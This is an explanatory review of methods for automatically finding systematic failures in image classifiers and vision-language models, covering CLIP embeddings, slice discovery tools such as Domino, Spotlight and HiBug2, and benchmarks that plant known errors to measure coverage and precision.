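# Automated discovery of systematic failures in multimodal models with language models and image generators

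## What automated failure discovery is and how its parts work

Automated failure discovery uses software to find the kinds of input on which an AI model fails. The models tested name objects in photographs, answer questions about pictures, or generate pictures from descriptions. Developers test these models before release, but the models still fail in ways nobody thought to check. Since about 2022, researchers have built pipelines that automate much of this search. Typically, a language model suggests a kind of failure, an image generator or photo search supplies matching images, and another model checks the answers.

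Most people would picture different shelves for the captions "a shelf with a few books" and "a shelf with many books". In *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023) used a system named MultiMon to find that CLIP, a component of many image generators, represents such captions as nearly the same. A generator that relies on CLIP therefore has very little information to distinguish them. If it draws the same shelf for both, at least one picture is wrong, which is the kind of failure these pipelines look for.

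### Encoders, embeddings and the other models involved

CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for texts. An encoder is the part of a model that turns its input into a list of numbers, several hundred of them in CLIP's case. This list is the input's embedding, and training arranges the embeddings so that similar items lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions in which two lists point:

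$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction, 0 for those at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For example, the toy embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. When Tong and colleagues had a language model write new pairs of captions that differ in words like "few" and "many", the mean similarity of their CLIP embeddings was 0.950. Two captions about bookshelves should have fairly similar embeddings anyway, so high similarity is a fault only if the meanings really differ. Erroneous agreement occurs when a model represents or answers two inputs with different meanings as if they were the same.

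*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. Training raises the similarity between each image and its own text and lowers the similarity between that image and the texts of other images. Because images and texts share one space, CLIP can work as a search engine that finds the photographs nearest to a sentence. It can also work as a classifier, which gives an image one label from a fixed list. To do this, it embeds "a photo of a fly", "a photo of a bee" and so on, and picks the one nearest to the image.

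A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text, so a researcher can show it the shelf and ask how many books are on it. A text-to-image generator draws an image from a written description, and a captioner describes an image in words. A judge is a model that decides whether another model's answer, or a generated image, is correct. These names describe roles, and the same program can have different roles in different studies. In the bookshelf case, the image generators are among the models being tested for failures. In most of the other work, a generator is a tool for supplying test pictures, though it has failures of its own.

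### From single mistakes to systematic failures

An individual failure is a single input that the model under test gets wrong. Every model has many of these, and one alone gives a developer little to act on. A systematic failure is a describable kind of input on which the model is wrong much more often than usual. A group of inputs that share a property, such as photographs of birds at night, is called a slice, and slice discovery means finding the slices with high error rates without knowing the property in advance. Systematic failures can be serious. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) cites models that detect collapsed lungs on X-rays by the drain that doctors insert as treatment, and so are often wrong about patients without one.

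The basic measure is the gap between the error rate inside the slice and the overall error rate. Suppose a bird classifier gets 500 of 10,000 labelled photographs wrong, an overall error rate of 5%. If 400 of the photographs show birds at night and it gets 100 of those wrong, the error rate in that slice is 25% and the gap is 20 percentage points. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, require the gap to exceed a threshold that the investigator must choose.

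Some studies, including one by Eyuboglu and colleagues, instead compare the slice with everything outside it. In the example, the remaining 9,600 photographs contain 400 errors, or 4.2%, so the gap becomes 20.8 points. The choice makes little difference for a small slice, but when a slice makes up half the data, the gap to the outside is twice the gap to the whole. Figures from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

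Differences and ratios can also give different impressions of the same result. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, tested a standard image classifier on generated pictures of flies. It was wrong on 0.48% of them, and on 4.11% when the description added that the fly was on a flower. The error rate rose by less than four percentage points, but it also rose nearly ninefold. The baseline is other pictures of flies, which is a fairer comparison than pictures of all objects, since some objects are harder to classify than others.

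Besides having a large gap, a group must be coherent, meaning that its members share something a person can recognise. The 500 misread bird photographs have an error rate of 100% as a group, but the group is useless because its members have only the model's failure in common. Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) include coherence in their definition in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*. They also subtract the error that no classifier could avoid, which is sensible because failing to recognise a bird in a pitch-black photograph doesn't reveal a flaw in the model. They have no way to measure this unavoidable error, so in practice they use only subgroups in which the right label is never in doubt and treat the unavoidable error as zero.

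A group can also have a high error rate by chance. If the bird classifier errs on 5% of photographs of every kind, a random group of ten will still contain three or more errors about 1.2% of the time. Among 1,000 such groups, eleven or twelve on average will have error rates of 30% or higher, and a language model could probably produce a plausible description for several of them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *GH-ESD* that a high error rate in a subgroup may also come from noisy grouping, or from a model that wrongly reported that images fit the description. New images can help test the description. If it names a real weakness, new images that fit it should also produce many errors. Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, require this of any group that is supposed to represent a bug. A description specific enough to be tested this way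 is a failure hypothesis.

### Propose, obtain, verify

The pipelines use quite different methods, but they all propose a kind of failure, obtain images that fit it, and then verify that the model under test gets them wrong.

To find the fly-on-a-flower failure, Wiles and colleagues first used a text-to-image generator to produce realistic photographs of flies and collected the ones that the classifier got wrong. A captioner described these images, for example as a fly in focus on a yellow flower with a blurred green background. Each caption served as a failure hypothesis. To test it, the researchers generated new images from the caption and compared the classifier's error rate on them with its error rate on flies in general. They then tested parts of the caption separately and dropped adjectives until only a short phrase about the flower remained. Including that phrase in the description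 raised the share of flies that the classifier labelled as bees from 0.0014% to 0.72%. The classifier had probably learned to treat flowers as a sign of bees.

Other systems fill each step differently.

Proposals for where a model might fail can come from people, language models or existing data. Metzen and colleagues have experts list the properties that matter in a given application and the values each can take, and a program combines them. Six properties with five values each give 15,625 combinations, so the program can test a selection in which, say, every pair of values occurs at least once. Gao and colleagues ask a language model for conditions in which a stop sign would be hard to see, and let the user decide which suggestions to pursue. *HiBug2* (2025) describes early methods that use existing data by clustering a model's errors by their embeddings and then having human experts or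 captioners describe each cluster. A language model asked about bicycles will offer difficulties that people commonly write about, such as a bicycle at night. Clusters of errors can reveal more unusual difficulties, but only if the dataset contains them.

*Obtaining images.* Existing labelled photographs are the safest material because someone has already recorded the right answer. But they include few rare situations, which are where one would expect models to fail. Gao and colleagues therefore use CLIP to search LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images from the web. Image generators can produce scenes that are scarce in every collection. A less drastic option is to edit a real photograph. *Differences That Matter* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) uses both generation and editing, and finds that edits yield fewer useful test images but show more precisely what the model reacts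 to. Metzen and colleagues warn that a generated image may show the right object in the wrong setting, the wrong object, or something that could hardly exist.

*Verifying* means comparing the model's output with a correct answer. A dataset may provide that answer. With generated images, the request can serve as the answer, so in the fly example "fly" was correct because the researchers had asked for a fly. This takes little work, but if the generator draws a bee by mistake, a classifier that answers "bee" is marked wrong. In Gao and colleagues' system, people mark each result as passed, failed or off-topic.

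A judge model usually checks a VLM's answers to open questions. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL* (Jain, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses one VLM to ask questions about photographs and another to decide whether each question was fair and whether the model under test answered it correctly. The fairness check matters because an unanswerable question always produces a "failure". Liu and colleagues treat the answer that several other models agree on as correct, assuming that the model under test will rarely be right when all the others are wrong. That seems reasonable for finding weaknesses peculiar to one model, but it cannot find a mistake that all the models make, because the consensus counts that mistake as correct.

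Researchers can measure how much error a judge adds by comparing its verdicts with human labels. *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) did this for an automatic tester run on eight VLMs, two of them commercial. Between 88.8% and 94.6% of the failures the tester confirmed were also failures according to the human labels, so even in this careful, recent system, 5.4% to 11.2% of confirmed failures were not real.

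### Natural failures and crafted noise

In an older line of research, an attacker makes an image model fail by computing a tiny change to a photograph's pixels, often too small to notice, that turns a correct answer into a wrong one. The altered images are the classic adversarial examples. The failures discussed here involve *natural adversarial examples*, which *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (2024) defines as realistic images that a classifier gets wrong although nobody has tampered with them. An ordinary photograph of a fly on a flower can be one.

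*Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) argues that a model's resistance to crafted changes is not necessarily a valid measure of its resistance to ordinary disturbances such as measurement errors. Crafted noise can also show that a model is fragile without identifying the kinds of images it fails on, so a developer does not learn what kind of photograph to collect.

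The boundary between natural failures and adversarial attacks is not sharp. Metzen and colleagues call their own method an attack because it searches for the descriptions that do the most damage, and generated images are not strictly natural. "Natural" here describes the kind of scene, which could occur without an adversary, even if the search that found it was adversarial.

### Why researchers automated the search

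The usual way to test a model is with a benchmark, a fixed set of inputs with known answers. Benchmarks take a lot of work to build by hand. For the 42 slices in the test set that accompanies GH-ESD, Zhang and colleagues report 1,500 person-hours of annotation, about 36 hours per slice, not counting the experts' work in defining the slices. Benchmarks also contain only what their makers thought of, and Jain and colleagues note that people tend to notice the prominent objects in a picture and overlook the details. Liu and colleagues complain that results are often reduced to a single score, which barely reflects a serious weakness on a rare kind of input. The problem is worse with strong models, which make too few errors on a benchmark to show a pattern.

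Software engineers long ago addressed a similar problem with fuzz testing, in which a program generates many systematic variations of a few sample inputs and runs them all. *FuzzingRL* (2026) applies the idea to VLMs. Automation clearly produces more tests, but it is less clear that those tests cover a wider range. Jain and colleagues suggest that language models avoid the fatigue and cognitive biases of human testers. They certainly avoid fatigue, but they learned what is worth asking from text that people wrote, so they may well focus on the same things people do.

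A failure discovery method can be judged by its coverage, the share of a model's real systematic failures that it finds, and its precision, the share of its reported failures that are real. Researchers can estimate precision by checking a sample of the reported failures, but coverage is much harder to estimate because nobody has a complete list of a model's failures. To find failures, researchers have grouped errors on labelled photographs, compared embeddings, generated images to order, retrieved real images from the web, or adapted the search to the model's answers. Some have also planted errors in models so that they know in advance what a search should find. To test whether the findings hold up, researchers have shown them to people, tried them on other models, and retrained the faulty model to see whether the errors go away.

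## Finding error groups in real labelled images

The most direct way to look for systematic failures is to examine a model's mistakes on labelled photographs. The labels show which answers are wrong, and the remaining task is to find what those answers have in common. *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026), a project on small VLMs that run on a user's device, calls this kind of search "passive mining" because it uses only labelled data that developers already have.

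The photographs should come from a validation set, images the developers kept out of training, because a network can memorise its training images, including the unusual ones, and then make almost no mistakes on them.

### What a slice discovery method has to do

Eyuboglu and colleagues, who built Domino, stated the problem formally. A slice discovery method receives a trained classifier and $n$ labelled images. The images also belong to $k$ hidden slices, which an expert would recognise but nobody has annotated, and the classifier does worse inside each of these slices than outside it by more than a chosen margin. The method must return a set of slicing functions. A slicing function $\psi$ takes an image $X$ and its label $Y$ and gives 1 if the image belongs to the group and 0 if it doesn't. The method succeeds if, for every hidden slice $S^{(u)}$, at least one slicing function $\psi^{(v)}$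 satisfies

$$P\big(S^{(u)}=1 \mid \psi^{(v)}(X,Y)=1\big) > \beta$$

In words, more than a share $\beta$ of the images in at least one returned group must come from the hidden slice. The share of a group's images that come from the hidden slice is that group's precision, which is separate from the precision of a whole method.

In the earlier example of 400 photographs of birds at night, suppose $\beta$ is 0.8. A function that picks out 50 photographs, 45 of them night-time birds, has a precision of 0.9 and succeeds, although it misses 355 of the 400. That seems acceptable for a tool whose user looks at a few typical images and works out what they share. A more serious weakness is that the criterion does not penalize extra groups. A method can improve its chances of matching a hidden slice by returning thousands of groups, but its user would then have to look through them all.

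### How Domino groups the errors

Domino first turns every photograph into its CLIP embedding. Chest X-rays look very different from most pictures on the web, so Eyuboglu and colleagues trained encoders for them on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. From the classifier, Domino needs only its predictions, so it also works with models that a developer can reach only through an online service.

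The next step is to fit a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several groups and estimates both what each group is like and which images belong to it. In an ordinary mixture model, a group is just a cloud of points in the embedding space, with a centre and a spread. Domino also gives each group its own frequencies of true labels and of predictions. One group might contain dim outdoor scenes whose label is always "bird", but for which the classifier answers "no bird" 40% of the time. The fitting procedure alternates between assigning images to groups and re-estimating the groups from their images, and it seeks to maximise

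$$\sum_i \log \sum_j \pi_j\, f_j(z_i)\,\big[a_j(y_i)\, b_j(\hat{y}_i)\big]^{\gamma}$$

The outer sum runs over the images and the inner sum over the groups. Image $i$ has embedding $z_i$, true label $y_i$ and prediction $\hat{y}_i$. Group $j$ contains a share $\pi_j$ of the images, $f_j$ describes how its embeddings are distributed, and $a_j$ and $b_j$ are the frequencies of its labels and predictions.

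The exponent $\gamma$ sets how much the label and the prediction count compared with the image's appearance. At $\gamma = 0$, Domino clusters images by appearance alone. The label and prediction need extra weight because an embedding's many dimensions can easily outweigh the single fact of whether the answer was right. Suppose the classifier answers "no bird" for a photograph of an owl, and this answer has a probability of 0.3 in group A and 0.9 in group B. At $\gamma = 1$, the prediction favours group B by 3 to 1, which a modest difference in appearance can outweigh. Eyuboglu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 10, which raises the ratio to $3^{10}$, or about 59,000 to 1. A high $\gamma$ can also put images that look quite different in the same group because the classifier made the same mistake on them. Lowering $\gamma$ can therefore help when the groups look incoherent, and raising it can help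 when they contain few errors.

Domino fits 25 groups, many of which contain mostly correct predictions. To find the groups with many errors, it compares the frequencies of labels and predictions in each group and keeps the groups where they differ most. In the group of dim scenes, 100% of the labels but only 60% of the predictions are "bird", so the differences for "bird" and "no bird" add up to 0.8. This score can miss errors that cancel out. If half of a group are birds that the classifier misses and the other half are empty scenes where it predicts a bird, the frequencies match and the score is 0, even though every prediction is wrong. Domino makes such mixtures less likely by starting each group with images that almost all share the same true label and the same prediction.

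A confusion matrix is a much simpler tool than Domino and sometimes does better. It is a table that counts images by true label and predicted label, and each cell can serve as a group. In Eyuboglu and colleagues' tests on natural images, these cells matched the hidden slices better than Domino's groups did when the classifier had learned a misleading association. This makes sense because if a classifier takes open sky as a sign of a bird, most of the images it wrongly labels as birds will show sky, so the cell for those errors already contains the slice. Domino did better on slices that were rare in training or had unreliable labels.

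### Spotlight and error directions

CLIP's embeddings describe what CLIP registers in a picture, which may differ from what the model under test registers. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, an earlier method that partly inspired Domino, searched the final layer of the tested model itself. They look for a region of that space where the average loss is as high as possible. For a classifier, the loss is higher the less probability the model gave to the right answer, so a confident mistake counts for more than a hesitant one. An image with embedding $x_i$ gets the weight

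$$k_i = \max\big(1 - \tau\lVert x_i - \mu\rVert^2,\ 0\big)$$

which is 1 at the region's centre $\mu$ and falls to 0 at its edge, with a larger $\tau$ giving a smaller region. The program adjusts $\mu$ and $\tau$ to maximise the weighted average loss. Left alone, it could shrink the region to the single worst image, so the weights must add up to at least a minimum size. d'Eon and colleagues tried sizes from 0.1% to 10% of the data and settled on 2% for images, because smaller regions showed no visible pattern and larger ones took in too much. After finding one region, the program reduces the loss of the images inside it and searches again.

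They applied this to a classifier that predicts the perceived gender of faces. Five searches found faces in profile, young children, shadowed or obscured faces, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces, although the program had no access to labels for age or race. The images with the highest individual losses were a mix of blurred, badly lit and oddly framed pictures. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the regions combined images from different official categories. One contained people at work, where it is hard to tell whether the label refers to the person, the task or some object, and another contained green plants, often with an animal hiding among them. Results on chest X-rays were less convincing. The researchers could recognise two of the patterns, but both were about as easy to see by sorting the images by loss.

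The loss records only how wrong an answer was, so Spotlight cannot use it to tell a missed bird from a falsely reported one. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) suggest in *CB-SLICE* that this kind of signal separates different failures poorly. They ran several methods on ordinary networks with known weak groups and checked the ten most typical images in the best-matching group. Depending on the dataset, 44% to 75% of Domino's images belonged to the known weak group, compared with 0% to 25% of Spotlight's. Each dataset had only two known groups, so Spotlight could have found real weaknesses that the test did not count. Still, its results were close to those of plain clustering, which ignores errors.

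Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, went back to CLIP embeddings but replaced groups with a dividing line. For each class, they train a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier that separates two sets of points with a flat boundary. Its task is to predict from an image's embedding $x$ whether the model under test got the image right, and it does so with a score

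$$h(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

A negative score predicts a mistake. The vector $w$ is perpendicular to the boundary, so images become harder for the tested model as one moves in the direction opposite to $w$. Jain, Lawrence and colleagues avoided the tested model's own embeddings because of memorisation. For example, if the model has memorised the few older women in its training data, it may embed them quite differently from older women who were not in that data.

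In one experiment, the researchers trained a model to tell old faces from young ones on data with four times as many old men as old women, and four times as many young women as young men. Old women and young men made up 33% of the dataset but 89% of the images that the method flagged as likely mistakes. The accuracy of the dividing line on held-out images also indicates how consistent a failure is. This accuracy rose as they strengthened the link between age and gender in the training data.

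The method also gave useful leads when no weakness had been deliberately introduced. In the class of chest X-rays without fluid around the lungs, images taken from front to back made up 38% of the class, 55% of the model's errors and 60% of the images the method flagged. Radiographers often take front-to-back images of patients who are too ill to stand, so the model may be treating the way the X-ray was taken as evidence of illness.

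A flat boundary can only capture a simple pattern, which helps keep the error groups coherent. But each class gets only one boundary, so the method finds at most one failure per class, the most prominent. If a classifier fails on white cats on grass and also on cats in boxes, the boundary will describe the more common problem or a blend of the two, while Domino can put them in separate groups.

These methods group images that a model gets wrong, but they don't explain the errors, whichever embedding they use. Konforti and colleagues instead examine models that first predict named features, such as a bird's size, and then derive the label from those features. One of their test sets contains land birds and water birds whose backgrounds usually match their type. Their model classified about 80% of the land birds on water correctly, although errors on this test set are usually attributed to models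 judging by the background. In one group of errors, the model had wrongly judged land birds to be medium-sized, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were water birds. This diagnosis is more specific than "land birds on water", but it requires reliable feature annotations and a model that predicts features first.

### Tagging the images first

Clusters in an embedding space are often hard to interpret. *HiBug2* therefore first describes every image with a fixed set of tags and then looks for combinations of tags with high error rates. This gives every group a definition that a person can read. The tags are the possible values of visual characteristics, called attributes. For example, the attribute "object pose" has tags such as "standing" and "lying down".

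HiBug2 uses a version of GPT that accepts images to propose the attributes. It prompts the model for properties of the main object, of the background and of the whole image, such as lighting or sharpness. It also prompts the model to describe the differences between pairs of images from the dataset, which can reveal peculiarities of the data that a general question would miss. For classification, it also prompts for properties that could make two similar categories hard to tell apart.

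The model next drafts a list of tags for each attribute and extends it after seeing a sample of the images. Using a fixed list matters because an earlier version of the system produced "young", "teens" and "12" as tags for age, which would put similar people in different groups. Finally, the model tags every image, with "not visible" as an option for some attributes. This takes about half an hour for 10,000 images with 50 queries running at once.

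With 30 attributes of five tags each, there are 507,500 ways to combine tags from three attributes and about 17 million ways to combine tags from four. HiBug2 drops every group with fewer than ten images. Adding a tag can never make a group larger, so the program starts with short combinations and builds longer ones only from the groups that remain. If only nine teddy bears are both white and sitting, for example, it doesn't check white, sitting teddy bears indoors. It can't use error rates in the same way, since a group with a low error rate may contain a smaller group with a high one. The method was about 115 times as fast as trying every combination for three attributes and 510 times as fast for four. The results depend only on the images, so a developer can reuse them for another model, and filtering the groups by that model's errors takes just a few seconds.

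HiBug2's main classification experiment used images of five kinds of bear from ImageNet, including teddy bears. It counted a combination of three tags as an error slice if the model's accuracy on images with those tags was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy. It found 1,086 error slices for ResNet18, a standard image classifier, and 499 for CLIP and 384 for BLIP, two models that link images and text. Some of these slices are plausible and useful. ResNet18 had trouble telling white teddy bears from polar bears, and BLIP tended to mistake black bears for sloth bears when the picture included something man-made, such as a zoo fence.

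The totals are much less informative than the examples, because the 1,086 slices are certainly not all separate faults. Many slices overlap, and the team's experiment indicates that they share causes. After the team retrained ResNet18 on 20 more images of white, sitting teddy bears, accuracy rose from 50% to 87.5% on that slice and from 84.0% to 86.2% on slices that shared one of the two tags. Accuracy on unrelated slices fell from 82.9% to 79.1%, probably because the model adapted too closely to the new images.

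Chance probably accounts for some of them too. ResNet18 was right on 78% of a separate set of test images. A model with that accuracy will get at least five images wrong in about 5% of random groups of ten, which is enough to make the group an error slice. Two wrong tags can also shift the accuracy of a ten-image slice by 20 points, which is the entire threshold, so HiBug2's argument that occasional tagging mistakes hardly affect a slice's average holds for large slices but not for ones this small.

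Zhang and colleagues tested HiBug2 on object detection errors that experts had already sorted into slices, and used a fairly lenient language model to judge the results. HiBug2's 3,666 tag combinations covered 71% of the slices, but only 36% of the combinations were related to any slice. Zhang and colleagues' own method covered 90% of the slices with only 102 descriptions, 74% of which were related to a slice. A new method is expected to do well on its makers' benchmark, but their explanation for the difference is convincing. A sentence can say that a person is hiding part of a bicycle, which the tags "bicycle" and "occluded" cannot express, or that a dumpster looks like a truck, which is hard to express with any list of tags.

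Their method also drops the fixed error threshold. A VLM scores how well each object fits a sentence, and the sentence counts as a failure only if errors become more common as the fit improves. The original version uses the steepest trend in any stretch of the data, which adds another way for chance patterns to count as failures. A stricter variant based on rank correlation did equally well and remained stable after a correction for testing many sentences at once, so the idea seems sound.

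### What the validation set leaves out

All these methods start from errors on real images with known labels, so no image generator or judge model can add mistakes. But the labels are imperfect. d'Eon and colleagues found an ImageNet picture, labelled "pizza", of a squirrel holding a slice of pizza. A model that answers "squirrel" is marked wrong even though the picture shows one.

The methods cannot find failures on images that are missing from the validation set or too rare in it. If one photograph in a thousand shows a certain situation, a set of 5,000 will include about five of them, and HiBug2 discards any group smaller than ten. Zhang and colleagues had too few examples to settle whether cars largely hidden by trees are a real weakness. Jain, Lawrence and colleagues had too few errors overall on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, because a normally trained classifier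 was right 93% of the time. So for their main experiment they trained a weaker one on a fifth of the data.

Even when the validation images include a failure, the mix of images affects how well a search finds it. Domino's precision on the data with land and water birds was 100% in Zhang and colleagues' tests but 53% for an ordinary network in Konforti and colleagues' tests. The tests may have differed in several ways, but one likely reason is that Konforti and colleagues replaced the official validation set, in which background and bird type are not linked, with images from the training data, where birds on mismatched backgrounds are rare. A developer who doesn't yet know about the weakness is more likely to have a validation set that resembles the training data. Eyuboglu and colleagues and d'Eon and colleagues both warn that a search that finds nothing may give developers a false sense of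 security.

HiBug2 also tries to get past this limit by predicting error slices that the validation set does not show. One technique takes a known error slice and replaces one of its tags with the most similar alternative, so trouble with white teddy bears might suggest trouble with cream-coloured ones. Another asks GPT for difficult combinations without telling it anything about the model's errors. In the classification experiment, performance on the predicted slices was 7.6% below the model's overall level with tag replacement and 18.4% below it with GPT's suggestions. In object detection, the drop was larger with tag replacement (64.6%) than with GPT's suggestions (18.0%). The predictions were better than guesswork, but each remains a hypothesis until someone obtains images that fit it.

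## Tests with planted errors and the measurement of coverage

Coverage can't be calculated as a share of all failures on a real model, because the total number of failures is unknown. If a search reports twelve real failures, the model might have fifteen in total or five hundred. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* that a complete list would require checking the model on every group of images a person could describe, which isn't realistic for photographs.

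Some early evaluations measured only the size and error rate of the groups that a method returned. These figures don't show whether a group is coherent, and they can mislead even when the group is coherent. Suppose a model recognises 90% of zebras photographed with people. A method that returns only the missed 10% would report an error rate of 100%, as if the model never recognised such zebras.

Researchers therefore plant failures by training a model to do badly on a group they choose. They then run the discovery method without specifying the group and check whether the method finds it.

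### Domino's benchmark

Eyuboglu and colleagues built a large test of this kind to evaluate Domino. They first surveyed failures reported in real systems and sorted them by cause. Some models do badly on cases that are rare in their training data, such as an uncommon type of hip fracture. Others rely on misleading cues, such as the ink marks that dermatologists draw around suspicious moles. Others learn from labels that are unreliable for one kind of image.

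The team then reproduced each cause in datasets with detailed labels. For rare slices, they cut a subcategory to between 1% and 10% of its class. For correlation slices, they selected images so that the right answer correlated with some other property, at a strength between 0.2 and 0.8. For noisy-label slices, they gave each image in one subcategory a 1% to 30% chance of a wrong label. They trained a separate network on each dataset and kept the network only if its accuracy was at least ten percentage points lower inside the chosen slice than outside it. This produced 1,235 settings: 984 with ordinary photographs, 221 with chest X-rays and 30 with recordings of brain activity.

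The main measure was precision among the top $k$ items, with $k = 10$. Let $T$ be a planted slice, $G$ a group that the method returns, and $x_1, \dots, x_k$ the images that the method places in $G$ with the most confidence. Then

$$P_k(T,G) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{r=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[x_r \in T]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If seven of the top ten images come from the planted slice, the precision is 0.7. Each planted slice is scored against whichever returned group matches it best.

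Domino identified the planted slice in 36% of the settings, while earlier methods did so in at most 23%. Correlation slices, the type on which a plain confusion matrix could beat Domino's clustering, make up 706 of the 1,235 settings (57%). A different mix of slices would have changed both the 36% and Domino's lead.

Precision among the top ten can make a group look purer than it is. In Konforti and colleagues' test of an ordinary network on land birds and water birds, about half of the top ten images in Domino's best-matching groups came from the known weak groups, but only 5% of all the images in those Domino groups did. A user who looked past the first few images would probably have stopped seeing the pattern.

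A method can score low even when it finds real failures, because a trained network also has weaknesses that nobody planted. Konforti and colleagues planted two weaknesses in a network that adds pairs of handwritten digits. Their method also found that the network often read a 3 on the right as a 2, and so answered 5 instead of 6. This discovery is useful, but it doesn't raise the score in a test that counts only planted failures.

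To remove this ambiguity, Eyuboglu and colleagues also used simulated models, which are programs that draw answers at random with chosen error rates. For photographs, the simulated answers were right about 40% of the time inside the slice and 75% of the time outside it. The errors outside were scattered at random, so there was almost certainly no other pattern to find. Methods often scored higher on these models than on trained ones, partly because of the lack of other patterns and partly because the planted weakness was usually more severe.

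### SpotCheck and its complete list of failures

Plumb and colleagues also controlled the images. Their benchmark, SpotCheck, uses simple drawings of squares, rectangles, circles and text that vary in properties such as colour, size and texture. The model under test classifies drawings by whether they contain a square. A planted failure is a combination of five to seven properties, for example an orange striped square with text on a speckled background. Every training image with that combination has the wrong label, so the model learns to misclassify such images.

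The team trained 100 networks with one to three planted failures each. Accuracy was about 99% outside the groups with planted failures and close to zero inside them, so the networks could not have another serious weakness. With a complete list of failures, the team could measure both coverage and precision.

Let $T_1, \dots, T_M$ be the planted failures and $G_1, \dots, G_K$ the groups that a method reports. The precision of a group with respect to a failure is the share of its images that come from that failure:

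$$p(G,T) = \frac{|G \cap T|}{|G|}$$

A group belongs to a failure if this precision is at least 0.8. The recall of a failure, $r(T)$, is the share of its images that appear in the groups belonging to it, taken together. The *discovery rate* is the share of planted failures with a recall of at least 0.8, and the *false discovery rate* is the share of reported groups that belong to no planted failure:

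$$\text{DR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[r(T_m) \ge 0.8]$$

$$\text{FDR} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\big[\max_m p(G_k,T_m) < 0.8\big]$$

The discovery rate thus measures coverage, and one minus the false discovery rate is the precision of the method as a whole.

Suppose a model has two planted failures, A and B, with 100 images each, and a method reports three groups. The first has 50 images, 45 of them from A, and the second has 45 images, 40 of them from A. Both groups belong to A and together contain 85% of its images, so the method has found A. The third group has 60 images, 45 from B and 15 from A. Its precision for B is only 0.75, so it belongs to neither failure. The discovery rate is 1/2 and the false discovery rate is 1/3, although every image in the third group comes from a planted failure.

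Plumb and colleagues tested four methods, including Barlow, an older method that splits the images with a decision tree, and their own PlaneSpot, which reduces the tested model's embeddings to two dimensions before clustering them. They then repeated the experiment on COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, with planted failures such as "zebras" or "elephants with people". Yu and colleagues later ran three of the methods on 886 publicly available settings from Domino's benchmark.

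| Method | Drawings: discovery rate | Drawings: false discovery rate | COCO: discovery rate | Domino's benchmark: precision in the top ten (correlation / rare / noisy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% | not tested |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% | 32% / 29% / 43% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% | 36% / 53% / 52% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% | 26% / 18% / 29% |

Discovery rates were much lower on photographs, even though Plumb and colleagues relaxed both thresholds from 0.8 to 0.5. They advise against treating the SpotCheck figures as estimates of performance on realistic data. The ranking of methods also depends so much on the benchmark that it is hard to name a best one. PlaneSpot did best on its developers' two tests but worst on Domino's benchmark, where Yu and colleagues' own method came first with 47% to 61%.

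Each method could return ten groups, but Plumb and colleagues calculated these low false discovery rates from only as many of the top-ranked groups as the discovery rate required. They also left out the cases in which a method found nothing. A user without the list of planted failures wouldn't know where to stop reading, and would probably see more false groups.

Methods most often missed a failure because they merged it with others, as in the third group of the example. Depending on the method, 33% to 57% of the images in missed failures were in a group that combined several failures. The team examined ten of the cases in which PlaneSpot merged failures most. In eight of them, the failures were clearly separate on the two-dimensional map, so the error came from the clustering rather than the embedding.

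Discovery rates also fell as the number of planted failures rose from one to three. This matters because Domino's benchmark uses models with a single planted failure, while a real model may have many. All the methods except Spotlight did worse on more specific failures. Every method was less likely to find failures that depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the picture.

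A method's settings could matter as much as the choice of method. In a tuning experiment, Spotlight found 88% of the planted failures when its minimum group size was 1% or 2% of the data, but only about half at 0.5% or 4%. The 1% and 2% settings did equally well on average, but each was better at finding failures of a different specificity. Plumb and colleagues could choose good settings because they had 20 extra models with known failures to practise on, which a developer testing a real model does not have.

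### Patterns that arise by chance

A real model also lacks a list of false patterns, so groups that look bad by chance, as in the earlier bird example, are hard to tell from real failures. Take 500 candidate slices of 20 images each, and suppose that the model's true error rate is 10% in every one of them. An average slice will contain two errors. The chance that a slice contains at least six is

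$$P(X \ge 6) = \sum_{i=6}^{20}\binom{20}{i}\,0.1^i\,0.9^{20-i} \approx 0.011$$

or about 1.1%. Among 500 slices, five or six will therefore look three times worse than average for no reason. If the slices don't overlap, the chance of seeing at least one such slice is over 99%. The example also assumes that someone fixed the slices before looking at the errors. A method that builds its groups around the errors has more freedom, so it can produce even stronger false patterns.

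Confirming a slice requires new images, because the slice was selected for its errors on the original ones. On 20 new images, a false slice has only a 1.1% chance of reaching six errors. But a slice with a true error rate of 30% would reach six only 58% of the time, so this check would reject about two in five real failures. With 100 new images per slice and a threshold of 20 errors, a false slice would pass about 0.2% of the time and a real one about 99% of the time.

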